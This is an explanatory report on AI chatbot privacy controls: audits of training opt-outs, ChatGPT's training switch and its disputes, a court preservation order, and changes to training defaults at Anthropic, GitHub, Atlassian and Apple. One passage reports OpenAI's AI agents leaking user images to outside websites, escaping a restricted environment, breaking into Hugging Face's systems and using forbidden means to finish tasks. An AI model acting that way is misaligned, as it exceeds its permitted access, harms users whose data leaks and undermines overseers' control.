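The examples vary in strength. Meta AI's promise of secrecy is plainly misleading if employees or contractors can read the chat. But asking for room dimensions is what a good furniture salesperson would do, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can be helpful. ChatGPT's offer to read a lab report came with advice to leave out the person's name and ID number. The Meta AI training example depends on location, since Meta offers an objection form in Europe.

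CDT presents the examples as illustrations and warns that a chatbot may respond differently another time. The classification therefore can't show how common each pattern is, or whether ChatGPT uses more of them than Claude. It is useful as a list of things to look for, including ways a refusal can fail that a count of settings would miss. For example, someone who has turned off training may still tell a chatbot a secret because it promised to keep it.

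CDT recommends that companies train on people's data only if they opt in. It also wants companies to give people simple notice when data practices change, and time to adjust their settings before the new terms apply.

### Thirty products and 788 controls

Kochar and colleagues tried to count the controls across a larger part of the industry. They started with the ten largest technology companies and the ten most valuable AI companies on published rankings, then added xAI and DeepSeek because many people use their chatbots. Four of the 22 companies had no AI assistant or agent platform open to the public. The other 18 had 30 such products in total, from ChatGPT and Apple's Siri to platforms where programmers build their own agents.

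In October 2026 they collected the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for these products. Unlike the Stanford team, they used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find the pages. A second AI agent rechecked each page, and then the researchers reviewed every page and added some by hand. They listed every documented control that lets someone stop or limit a data practice or an AI behavior, and used the model to sort the controls into 32 types.

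The researchers counted 788 settings and actions, an average of 26 per product. DeepSeek had 9, ChatGPT 48 and Databricks' platform for building agents 51. These totals are a poor measure of how well a product protects people. About a quarter of the 788 fall outside the researchers' own definition of a privacy preference control, including 73 ways to delete data and settings for marketing emails and parental supervision. A high number can also mean that a company makes people refuse the same thing on several screens. The researchers found 37 controls over training in 18 products, about two for each, so a person who finds one may have missed another.

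The counts for particular refusals are more informative. The number of products varies by row because some refusals do not apply to some products.

| A person can refuse or limit | Products with a documented control | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 18 of 28 | 64% | 46–79% |
| Training | 18 of 29 | 62% | 44–77% |
| Sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 | 48% | 31–66% |
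| Analytics or use for product improvement | 7 of 29 | 24% | 12–42% |
| Capture of screen and activity | 4 of 18 | 22% | 9–45% |
| Human review | 6 of 30 | 20% | 10–37% |

Eleven of the products, more than a third, have no documented training opt-out. Some may not need one, because the sample includes services for programmers and businesses, which often exclude customer data from training unless the customer agrees. The published counts don't identify the 11 products or show how many of them train on user data.

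A company may still use people's chats to improve its product after they turn off training, for example by studying how they use a feature or testing a new version on their past requests. Only seven products document a way to refuse these other uses, though a person who turns off training may reasonably assume that the company has stopped using their chats for its own purposes.

Kochar and colleagues also checked whether the documentation states the default, meaning what happens if a person does nothing. It did for only 40% of the settings and actions, and for 19% of the refusals that people must send to the company as a request. People who don't know the default can't tell whether they need to act, and may leave a switch alone because they assume it is already off.

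Some controls are weaker than their names suggest. Anthropic keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days, Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity, an AI search company, keeps its incognito conversations for 24 hours. Google gives safety as one reason for keeping chats briefly. The companies disclose these periods, but users can't tell from the words "incognito" and "temporary" how long a company will keep their chats.

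### What the confidence intervals mean

The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each share, because 30 products is a small number. If the 30 had been drawn at random from a very large pool of AI products, another random draw would probably have included a different number with a training opt-out. Intervals calculated this way contain the pool's true share in about 95 of every 100 such draws. On that assumption, the true share with a training opt-out could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 77%.

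Kochar and colleagues used a version called the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula and never goes below 0% or above 100%. The interval need not be centered on the observed share. For six products out of 30, or 20%, it runs from 10% to 37%. The paper plots the intervals without printing their limits, so the limits in the table are calculated from the published counts.

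However, the researchers chose products from large and valuable companies rather than at random, so the results may not apply to a small startup's chatbot. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also have three products each in the sample, and a company is likely to treat its own products alike. The uncertainty about AI products in general is therefore larger than the intervals suggest. For these 30 products alone, the uncertainty comes from missed pages and misread settings, which the intervals don't measure.

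The researchers worked from the United States, so they may have missed controls that companies offer only elsewhere. They may also have missed settings that appear only after signing in or under a business contract. Either omission would make the counts too low.

### Where the audits overlap

The best-supported finding is that consumer chatbots train on user data by default, which the Stanford researchers and Christakis found separately for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It can't be extended to the 30 products that Kochar and colleagues studied, because those include business tools and their defaults are often undocumented.

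The Stanford researchers found passages on human review only in Google's and OpenAI's policies, while Christakis found that all five companies he compared reserve the right to it. These results differ less than they appear to, because the Stanford researchers were looking at people reading chats for model training, while Christakis also counted reading for safety, legal and support purposes. That is why Anthropic appears in his comparison. Kochar and colleagues found that few products let people refuse human review. They had not planned to count this refusal separately, but added a category for it when they found such controls during the audit.

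Anthropic moved to an opt-out for training in September 2025, after the Stanford team read the policies and before Christakis did. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American users, with personalized ads on by default. Eight months later, Kochar and colleagues found a control over ad personalization in 10 of the 23 products to which the question applied.

None of the four audits tests whether a control works. The only relevant example is the researcher in CDT's table, whose chat history disappeared after he turned off the data consent option. Christakis found the opposite in OpenAI's documentation, according to which chats stay visible when training is off. The researcher may have used a different control, his account may have malfunctioned, or the documentation may have been inaccurate at the time. Anyone with a spare account could check how the switch affects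 the chat list today, but checking how it affects the training data would require access to OpenAI's records.

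## ChatGPT's training switch

ChatGPT had been public for about five months before its settings let users refuse training. On April 25, 2023, OpenAI added a switch that turned off chat history and training together, as Roth reported in *OpenAI will let you turn off your chat history in ChatGPT*. Users who kept their conversations out of training this way also had to stop saving them.

Business customers had received better terms eight weeks earlier. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has trained on data sent through its API (which other companies' software uses to call its models) only if the customer opts in, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Will No Longer Use Customer Data To Train Its Models*.

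### Losing chat history

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people, all but one of them ChatGPT users, for 60 to 90 minutes each in July and August 2023, when turning off training still meant losing chat history. Most did not know they could refuse training. Once the conversation turned to the controls, all but one of those asked found the switch, but four did not want to use it because they would lose their history, and a fifth hesitated. One of the four said that giving OpenAI her data felt "like something mandatory".

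Users could refuse training and keep their chat history by filling in an OpenAI web form, which was linked from an answer in a help article. None of the participants found the form on their own. One woman guessed that a form so hard to find would also be complicated, and said she probably wouldn't fill it in. By November 2023 OpenAI had disabled the form and was sending people to its privacy portal, a website for requests about personal data, but the help article still linked to the form.

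These people had found the switch but chose not to opt out because of what they would lose. Surveys of awareness miss this reason, though nineteen interviews are too few to show how common it was.

OpenAI separated the two settings about a year after it introduced them. *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* (May 1, 2024), an article on the technology site Beebom, reported that free and paying users could now turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and keep their chats. This was an improvement, but the setting's new name is less clear. The old name included the word "training", while the new one describes a benefit to other people and leaves users to work out what OpenAI does with their chats.

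### What the switch covers now

The switch is still on by default for personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*, the setting applies to the whole account, so if the teacher from the earlier example turns it off on her phone, it will also be off on her laptop.

The switch does not cover all training, though. The exceptions below come from OpenAI's help page on data controls and its page on model improvement.

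| Activity | What happens when the switch is off |
|---|---|
| Chats from before the refusal | The refusal covers only new conversations |
| A chat in which the person rates an answer | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Voice mode | A separate control decides |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The switch covers tasks, but a separate setting covers extra material from the user's coding environment |
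| Daybreak, a program for approved users doing sensitive security work | OpenAI may use the session to improve its models anyway |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI does not train on them, whatever the switch's position, unless the user saves them as regular chats and allows training |

Most of these exceptions affect few people. Daybreak users have applied for special access, and OpenAI says it makes the exception to strengthen its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The Codex setting matters more because a programmer's environment can contain an employer's code, and neither the switch nor a privacy portal request changes the setting.

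The feedback rule is the one most likely to affect an ordinary user. If the teacher has turned training off, spends thirty messages drafting a letter about a pupil and presses thumbs-up on the last version, OpenAI may then train on all thirty messages, including the early ones in which she described the pupil's family.

OpenAI treats releasing the conversation as her choice, since nobody has to rate an answer. The company does need to see what a rating refers to, but that justifies using only the rated answer and perhaps the question before it, not the whole conversation. A thumbs-up also looks like a comment on quality, so a person could press it dozens of times without connecting it to a setting they changed a year ago. OpenAI could hide the buttons from people who have refused training, or ask them to confirm before releasing the conversation. Either change would reduce the feedback it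 receives.

Six of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed expected to be able to refuse training one conversation at a time, as with a browser's private window. Temporary chats now come close to this, but they have a smaller version of the old problem because they do not appear in the history. OpenAI may also keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### One refusal or two

People can refuse training through either the switch or the privacy portal, and careful users have wondered whether they need to do both. On September 9, 2026, the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that the design made it look as though OpenAI could train on people's data even after they had turned off the switch. Thomas Sottiaux replied for OpenAI that this was "flatly false". He wrote that the two were independent ways to opt out and that OpenAI respected a choice made through either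 one. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a critical account of the dispute, agrees with Sottiaux on the facts, because OpenAI's documentation also states that "either option is sufficient".

That answer holds for ChatGPT conversations, but the two routes have not always covered the same products. In a version of its help page dated March 13, 2026, OpenAI said that a portal request also applied to Sora, its video generator, while the ChatGPT switch did not. The August version no longer mentions Sora. Contente was wrong about ChatGPT, but a user who had read the older page had good reason to use both the switch and the portal.

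Having two ways to opt out can also make people think their refusal failed when OpenAI had recorded it. If a portal request doesn't change the switch, someone who filed one would still see training turned on in the settings.

### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

On September 9 and 10, 2026, users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, discussed a complaint that OpenAI kept re-enabling the training setting. The user who started the thread said they had turned it off, made "a careful note" of when, and later found it on again. According to The AI Downside, which gives the fullest account of the thread, others reported the same problem. One had turned the setting off the week before and found it on that morning. Another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app.

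By contrast, several people said their switches had stayed off for months, and in some cases years. A number of them were in the EU. An OpenAI employee said in the thread that the company took "painstaking care" over privacy and went well beyond its legal obligations, but did not explain the reports.

At least five explanations fit some of the comments. They lead to different predictions, so people could tell them apart.

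| Explanation | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| OpenAI deliberately reset everyone | Nearly all refusals disappear at about the same time |
| A fault changed the stored choice | The switch is on for every device, and the changes cluster after a particular update |
| A fault affected only the display | One device has the switch on while another has it off, or reloading the page corrects it |
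| The account changed | The reset coincides with a new plan, a lapsed subscription or a different login |
| The person made a mistake | The switch was never off on that account, for example because they did not finish saving the change |

The reports of switches that stayed off are strong evidence against a general reset, but much weaker evidence against a fault, because most software faults affect only some users. The account change itself, or a fault it triggered, could explain the case of the person who had just resubscribed. The unaffected users were often European, perhaps because OpenAI handles European accounts differently, or only because a few Europeans happened to comment.

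Users can fail to opt out, or undo their choice, by mistake. OpenAI's web instructions end with selecting "Done" after turning the switch off, so someone who closes the window before that may not have saved the change. Someone with work and personal accounts can change the setting on the wrong one. If someone isn't signed in, clearing their browser data would presumably erase the choice. The original poster's note is better evidence than memory, but it records only when they moved the switch, not whether OpenAI saved the change.

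Nor can the thread show how often this happens. People whose setting is fine have little reason to write about it. Suppose that ten million users had turned training off and that a fault affected one in a thousand. That would be 10,000 people, enough for many angry threads, while 99.9% of refusals stayed in place. (Both numbers are invented.)

A user who finds the switch back on can look for the cause by checking a second device before changing anything, then checking the dates of recent payments and app updates. Outsiders could run a proper test with a few dozen spare accounts. They would turn training off on all of them and reload each page to confirm that the choice was saved. Then they would update the app on some accounts, start and cancel subscriptions on others, and leave the rest alone. If the switch turned back on only in the accounts with a subscription change, that would settle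 most of the argument.

OpenAI could probably answer faster from its own records, if it logs changes to the setting. It would need to count the accounts that went from off to on and check how many of those changes followed a user's click. The cause matters to anyone affected. If only the display was wrong, OpenAI kept obeying the refusal. If the stored choice changed, every chat between the reset and its discovery became eligible for training. Turning the switch off again would not exclude those chats, because a refusal covers only new conversations.

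### What the default cost some users

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. In 53 instances they had posted images that people had put into ChatGPT, as Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*. The images went to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. By September 25, hosting companies had removed most of them at OpenAI's request, but some were still online.

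All the images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Business customers' images would have been in those systems only if an administrator had opted in.

The disclosure was part of a wider investigation. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. It has since found other cases of agents using forbidden means to finish difficult tasks. The image leak was the first publicly known case of its agents mishandling user data. OpenAI expects the full investigation to take months.

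To train on a picture, OpenAI has to copy it into systems where engineers and agents work, and each copy can leak. The 53 images leaked this way, whereas most discussion of training opt-outs concerns what a model might learn from a chat and repeat to someone else. Anyone who had turned the switch off before uploading a photo would apparently have kept it out of that leak.

Allowing training can also mean that strangers read the chats. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI had paid contractors to read them, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. The effort, called Project Lily, used real conversations. OpenAI had removed usernames, but summaries from ChatGPT's memory feature could still give a reviewer extra context about the person, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026).

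In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, including one about non-sofic groups, the specialty of the mathematician Andreas Thom. OpenAI acknowledged that this result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun. Thom and his colleagues had discussed their research with ChatGPT before the announcement, and he asked OpenAI's researchers whether those chats could have been in the training data. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge, says he complained that they addressed only whether anyone had looked at his chats directly.

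OpenAI had said that its researchers and agents did not see other mathematicians' work before publication. It also said it could not entirely rule out that de-identified data from its products had helped improve its models. Thom objected that removing a name from a chat leaves the mathematical idea in it.

The dispute shows that OpenAI could not give Thom, who had missed the switch, a definite answer about what had happened to his unpublished ideas under the default setting. It is not evidence that OpenAI ignored a refusal, because Thom says he did not turn training off until the end of June 2026. It is also not evidence that his chats contributed to the result, which may have come entirely from published work.

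### A misunderstood opt-in

Some ChatGPT users lost control of their conversations through a setting that was off by default. ChatGPT lets people share a chat by creating a public link. In 2025 the panel that confirmed the new link included an unticked box labeled "Make this chat discoverable", and smaller text underneath explained that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches.

Some users ticked the box and then found that they had published very private conversations, which anyone could find by searching for pages on ChatGPT's website. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the panel on his blog, noted that many commentators were baffled that anyone could misunderstand it.

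The wording is clear to a reader who stops to think about it, but the panel appeared while people were busy sending something, under a heading saying that the public link already existed. They could easily take "discoverable" to mean that the friend would be able to open the link. They might also tick the box without reading the smaller text because they were in a hurry to copy the link.

OpenAI removed the option at the end of July 2025. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, called it a short-lived experiment that users had to opt in to, and conceded that it gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. OpenAI also worked to have the pages removed from search engines, though it could not delete copies other people had already made.

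An opt-in protects people who leave the box unticked. OpenAI records a tick as deliberate consent, so its record doesn't reveal who misread the box, just as it doesn't reveal who never found the training switch.

### Deleted chats and the New York Times case

A court can also override a user's choice. The New York Times and other news organizations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete those chats or use temporary ones. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

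Until then, OpenAI had erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, with some exceptions. Under the order, it had to keep ChatGPT's answers from those chats, which often reveal what the person asked. OpenAI opposed the order, citing its users' privacy, and lost. A few ChatGPT users tried to intervene, but the court denied their requests because they were not parties to the lawsuit.

The order spared ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, according to OpenAI's list, quoted in *OpenAI is retaining all ChatGPT logs "indefinitely." Here's who's affected*. Ordinary users who had turned off training were not exempt, because the training switch does not affect retention. Customers with zero data retention were in the strongest position, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

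OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. Wang formally approved the change on October 9, after both sides asked for it. The news organizations kept access to the chats already preserved, and OpenAI still had to keep preserving the deleted and temporary chats of some accounts.

The dispute then moved to chats that users had not deleted. In a letter to Wang on November 12, 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected to handing over tens of millions of conversations. It compared the demand to letting people who sue Google search the private emails of Gmail users. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's help pages still carried a note that "recent legal developments" might affect how long the company kept data, but users could not tell from the note whether it applied to them.

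### The five steps

OpenAI has described its training opt-out at four of the five steps. It answered reports about the fifth, whether a refusal lasts, with a general assurance.

| Step | OpenAI's account | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | The switch or a portal request is enough to refuse training on ChatGPT chats | The control exists and no longer costs the user their history, but it has exceptions |
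| Found | The switch is in Settings, under Data controls | Most users in two British surveys did not know, or were not sure, that they could refuse |
| Recorded | The choice belongs to the account and applies on every device | OpenAI's researchers could exclude users who had opted out from a study of chats |
| Obeyed | OpenAI respects the choice wherever a person makes it | No outsider has checked |
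| Lasting | OpenAI takes great care over privacy | Users' reports conflict |

Outsiders have had little success in finding out how the switch works. In a thread titled *Bug fix* on OpenAI's community forum, a user took a browser cookie value called "isOptedOut" for the training setting. Another participant read the code, which did not connect the value to training, and concluded that it more likely controls whether the cookie stores the user's account details.

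Another idea is to plant an invented phrase in a chat with training turned off and see whether a later model reproduces it. If it did, that would be serious evidence that OpenAI had not obeyed the setting. As with membership inference tests, a negative result would prove little unless the model reproduced phrases planted in accounts with training turned on.

The leaked images may be the best available clue to whether OpenAI obeyed the switch. If it had not, the agents' systems would also have held images from people who had opted out, and some of those would probably have leaked. Malki and colleagues found that 7.1% of the users they surveyed had opted out. At that rate, if each image is treated as an independent draw, the chance that none of the 53 images came from such a user is 0.929⁵³, or about 2%. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept refused data out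 of those systems.

The calculation depends on facts that nobody outside OpenAI knows. Several images may have come from the same person, and OpenAI itself checked which users had opted out. The 7.1% is also a rough estimate. If only 1% of users have opted out, the chance of finding no opt-outs among the 53 rises to 59% even if OpenAI ignores the switch. In that case, the leak would be almost no evidence either way.

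## When a company changes the default: Claude, GitHub Copilot, Atlassian and Apple

OpenAI was already training on ChatGPT users' data by default when it first gave them a switch to turn this off. Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian changed their rules after people had signed up, and each began training by default on data from at least some of its customers. Apple dropped its promise not to train its large models on users' interactions, but it asks users for permission first. All four changes came between August 2025 and September 2026.

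### Claude's pop-up

Anthropic used to train on a person's Claude conversations only if they had turned on a setting that allowed it, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. On August 28, 2025, it announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans unless the person refused. Customers under its commercial terms were exempt, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). These include companies, government bodies, educational institutions and anyone using Claude through the API.

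New users choose during sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up that asked them to accept the new terms and included a training switch, already on. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* explained that anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off allowed Anthropic to start training on their data immediately and to keep it for up to five years. The deadline was September 28 when Loizos (2025) covered the announcement in *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Anthropic's page now gives October 8, after which people had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

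Claude users had to choose whether to allow training, with "allow" already selected. Nobody who kept using Claude could miss the choice, which is an advantage over a notice by email. But people who thought "Accept" covered only the new terms would have agreed to training by mistake, and Anthropic's records would show them as having agreed.

The same switch also sets how long Anthropic keeps chats, which is 30 days for people who refuse training and five years for people who agree. Some connection is unavoidable, because a company can't train on chats that it has already deleted. But someone might be happy for Anthropic to train its next model on an October 2025 chat without wanting the company to keep it until October 2030, and the switch doesn't offer that combination. They can delete the chat, but that also keeps it out of future training.

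The new rule applies only to new or resumed chats, so a person who adds one question to a conversation from the year before makes that whole conversation eligible for training. Even when a user refuses, Anthropic may still train on conversations that it has flagged for safety review or that people have submitted as feedback, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' policies.

Anthropic's main stated reasons for the change were that participants would help its systems detect scams and abuse more accurately, with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations, and would help later models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. When Loizos asked what had prompted the change, the company referred her to its announcement, and she offered her own theories.

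### GitHub Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects, and its Copilot assistant writes and suggests code. GitHub had said it would not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings*. On March 25, 2026, it gave users 30 days' notice that it would start training on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans on April 24 unless they opted out. The data would include what users typed, Copilot's answers and the surrounding code, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

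The Copilot interaction data includes file names and project structure, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub may share it with Microsoft but not with outside companies that supply AI models. Copilot Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are students and teachers who get Copilot Pro free, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*.

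People on all three personal plans can refuse without upgrading. But the setting was on by default, and GitHub, unlike Anthropic, didn't make people choose before they could continue using the product. A programmer who skipped the notice in March and kept using Copilot was contributing code by the end of April.

The Decoder reports that GitHub kept the settings of people who had previously opted out. Those opt-outs presumably came from an older control over data collection, since GitHub had not been training on anyone's data. Users who had never opted out because GitHub had told them there was nothing to refuse got no such protection.

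### Atlassian

Atlassian sells software to organizations, mainly Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. As late as November 2025, the company said on its support pages that it would not train on customer data, including anything customers typed into its AI tools, according to Claw Times, a small news site.

In April 2026 Atlassian announced that this would change on August 17. According to its *Data practices built for responsible AI*, it began introducing new settings on April 16 and expected to finish by May 19, which left customers 90 days before the change. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* confirms that the change took effect on schedule. The company calls the arrangement "data contribution", which, like "Improve the model for everyone", leaves out the word "training".

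Atlassian's pages give the dates and confirm that the settings exist. The details by plan come from ITdaily's *Atlassian to use customer data for AI training* and from Claw Times, which agree where they overlap. Both distinguish in-app data, the content people write, from metadata, which describes characteristics of that content.

| Plan | In-app data | Metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Standard | On by default; an administrator can turn it off | On; the customer can't refuse |
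| Premium | Off by default; an administrator can turn it on | On; the customer can't refuse |
| Enterprise | Off by default; an administrator can turn it on | On by default; an administrator can turn it off |

Only Atlassian's Enterprise customers can refuse the use of both their metadata and their content. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* describes them as the only customers who can opt out, but that is true only for metadata. According to UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier*, Atlassian also excluded some customers from the program altogether, including organizations that manage their own encryption keys, use its government cloud or have obligations under HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

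According to The Stack, Atlassian promises that if a customer opts out, it will retrain the models that learned from that customer's data. This goes further than the other companies' promises. OpenAI's opt-out, for example, covers only new conversations. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Atlassian does the retraining, and the promise doesn't help Standard customers who object to sharing metadata, because they cannot opt out of that sharing.

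An administrator makes the choice. An employee who writes a frank Confluence page about a failed project has no setting of her own and may never learn what the administrator chose.

### Apple's question

In July 2026, when Apple described its latest foundation models, the general-purpose models behind features such as Siri, its principles for responsible AI still ruled out training them on users' personal data or interactions. After August, Apple added an exception for people who explicitly choose to help improve the models, according to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*.

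By September 14, Apple's American privacy page included the exception, but the French page still had the old promise, according to *Apple ouvre discrètement la porte à l'entraînement de ses IA* (Furno, 2026). Apple may have been slow to translate the new wording. The change mattered less in France because Siri AI, the new version of the assistant, was not available on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and Apple (2026) had given no date for it.

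Apple released iOS 27 that same day. People who turn on Siri AI see a setup screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", which asks them to let Apple collect and use what they say and type to Siri, Dictation and Translate. They can tap "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now", according to Miller (2026), in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*. They face no deadline, since the question appears only when they turn on the feature, and Apple doesn't train on these interactions unless they agree.

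Apple's design still favors agreement. MacTechNews points out that the button for sharing is blue, while the one for refusing is gray and sits below it. The refusal button's label, "Not Now", also suggests that Apple will ask again. A neutral screen would have two buttons of the same color, one labeled "Don't Share".

The four arrangements differ most in how much a person has to do to get each result.

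| Product | To allow training | To refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (personal plans) | Click "Accept" | Turn the switch off, then click "Accept" |
| GitHub Copilot (personal plans) | Do nothing | Learn of the change, find the setting and turn it off |
| Atlassian metadata (below Enterprise) | Do nothing | Not possible on these plans |
| Siri AI | Tap "Share Audio and Text" | Tap "Not Now" |

Of the four, only Apple makes refusing take the same effort as agreeing. It also asked users separately about the new use of their data. Before iOS 27, its setup screens had asked people whether they wanted to help improve Siri and Dictation. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Miller, who notes that Apple collects the same types of data under the new setting and that only the use has widened. Apple could have extended the old permission to cover foundation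 models, but it appears to have kept the two apart, since its privacy page lists them as separate settings.

However, "Not Now" doesn't cover search queries. When someone asks Siri to play an album or look up a fact, Apple stores the query and uses it to improve Search and Siri, whatever the person chose during setup. To stop this, they have to turn off a separate setting, "Help Apple Improve Search", according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Apple's use of audio and conversations is therefore opt-in, while its use of search queries is opt-out, and few people who have just tapped "Not Now" are likely to look for the second setting.

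Reviewers may also listen to recordings of people who agree. Under the older setting, Apple keeps recordings and transcripts for up to two years, and longer for the small portion that staff have reviewed, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. Under that setting, only Apple employees may review the audio. For iOS 27, Amber Neely of AppleInsider found the term "review personnel" and could not tell whether it includes contractors.

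### Why business customers get different terms

Anthropic and GitHub exempted their business plans, and OpenAI asks businesses to opt in. Data protection law is part of the reason. Under the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and one that handles it on a customer's instructions is a processor. Anthropic is a controller for the teacher's personal account. When a hospital buys Claude for its staff, Anthropic is normally the hospital's processor, and ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic's consumer privacy policy excludes this situation. If Anthropic trained its models on the hospital's chats for its own purposes, it would be a controller, and the hospital would have to justify handing over its patients' data.

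Bargaining power probably matters at least as much. A company with 5,000 employees has lawyers who read the terms, and it can take all 5,000 subscriptions elsewhere. It also has to protect its clients' confidential information and its own secrets. An individual can only accept the standard terms or leave.

Payment alone doesn't explain the difference, because people on Claude Max or Copilot Pro+ pay too and are still in the training default.

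Atlassian is a test of these explanations because its customers are organizations, yet it trains on data from many of them. Claw Times reports that Atlassian first removes identifying details and combines the data, which may reduce the legal difficulty. The remaining differences between customers closely follow price. Free and Standard customers share content unless they object, Premium customers share only metadata, and Enterprise customers can refuse both. UC Today describes this as a link between privacy and pricing. A large retailer on the Enterprise plan has more control than a small charity on the Standard plan, even if the charity's notes are more sensitive.

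The division also makes protection depend on which account a person uses, and most individuals don't have an IT department to warn them about the difference. Washington State University, for example, tells staff to use Copilot on university code only through the university's Business or Enterprise licenses. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows personal plans only if the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

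### Does better training require a default?

The main argument for training by default is that real conversations produce better models and that everyone benefits, including people who never think about the setting. GitHub has the most concrete evidence. Its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions after GitHub tested training on Microsoft employees' data. Apple's experience also supports this argument. It had relied on synthetic data made to resemble what customers write, but this data was not always representative, according to Gurman (2025), in *Apple, falling behind in AI, shifts strategy*.

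This is decent evidence that real data helps, though none of it shows how much. It's a weaker argument for collecting that data by default, because GitHub got its improvement from the staff of one company, and Apple apparently expects to learn something useful from volunteers. A company that wants everyone's data needs to show that the additional data is worth much more than what it could get by asking.

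Anthropic's safety argument for training on chats by default is weaker than it first appears. People running scams are unlikely to volunteer their chats, but they can also opt out, and Anthropic may train on flagged conversations even when users have refused. Those conversations include harmless ones flagged by mistake, which Anthropic needs to reduce false alarms. The default mainly adds ordinary chats and harmful ones that its systems missed. The missed ones are valuable but hard to find among millions of others.

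### The skewed sample

A better argument for the default is that volunteers are unrepresentative. In an invented example, a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 write in English and 2,000 in Welsh. Under an opt-in, 10% of the English speakers and 5% of the Welsh speakers agree to training, which gives 800 people and 100. Welsh speakers make up 20% of the users but only 11% of the training data. Under an opt-out, 5% of the English speakers and 10% of the Welsh speakers refuse, which leaves 7,600 and 1,800, and the Welsh share is 19%. The two groups' rates differ by a factor of two in both cases, but so few people refuse under the opt-out that the Welsh share barely changes.

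A company can partly correct for this by giving the Welsh conversations more weight or by paying more Welsh speakers to take part. But weighting can't add variety, since 100 people will still ask about a limited range of things. So the argument has some merit, particularly for small languages and rare uses.

The companies don't apply the argument for a complete sample consistently. GitHub excludes its business customers, who write a great deal of professional software. Atlassian takes written content by default from Free and Standard customers but not from Premium and Enterprise ones, so its sample leans toward organizations on cheaper plans. In some respects, these exclusions probably distort the data more than an individual opt-in would, and the companies accept them because those customers would object. It's hard to argue that a complete sample justifies using a freelance programmer's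 code when GitHub does without the code of its largest customers.

### Whether people had a real choice

Defenders of an opt-out can say that nobody has to take part. This is largely fair for Claude, where Anthropic told users that they were always in control of the setting. Everyone who continued had to deal with the question, but they could change their answer later and lost no features by refusing. The main complaint is that the answer was preselected. GitHub's users could also refuse, but they had to notice that they had a choice. Most Atlassian customers can keep their metadata out of training only by upgrading or leaving, so the defence doesn't hold for them.

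A changed default is harder to avoid for existing customers than for new ones, who can compare the terms before putting anything in. A team that has kept its documents in Confluence for eight years can't easily move them in the 90 days Atlassian allowed, and some customers may have chosen the product partly because of the old promise. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of people who picked Claude because it didn't train on their chats.

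### What silence shows

Companies can also treat people who leave the setting alone as having agreed, but this is only weak evidence of agreement. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, the chance that a participant was at least moderately concerned about training was roughly 26%, and it falls no lower than about 20% once we know they left the switch alone. This fits with the size of default effects in experiments.

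Similarly, according to the GDPR's introductory text, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not amount to consent. A company that trains by default in Europe therefore usually relies on legitimate interest, and must argue that its interests outweigh the person's. This is a more honest basis for the default because the company doesn't have to pretend that people agreed. It also makes evidence of the benefits more important, and Anthropic's announcement includes no measurements.

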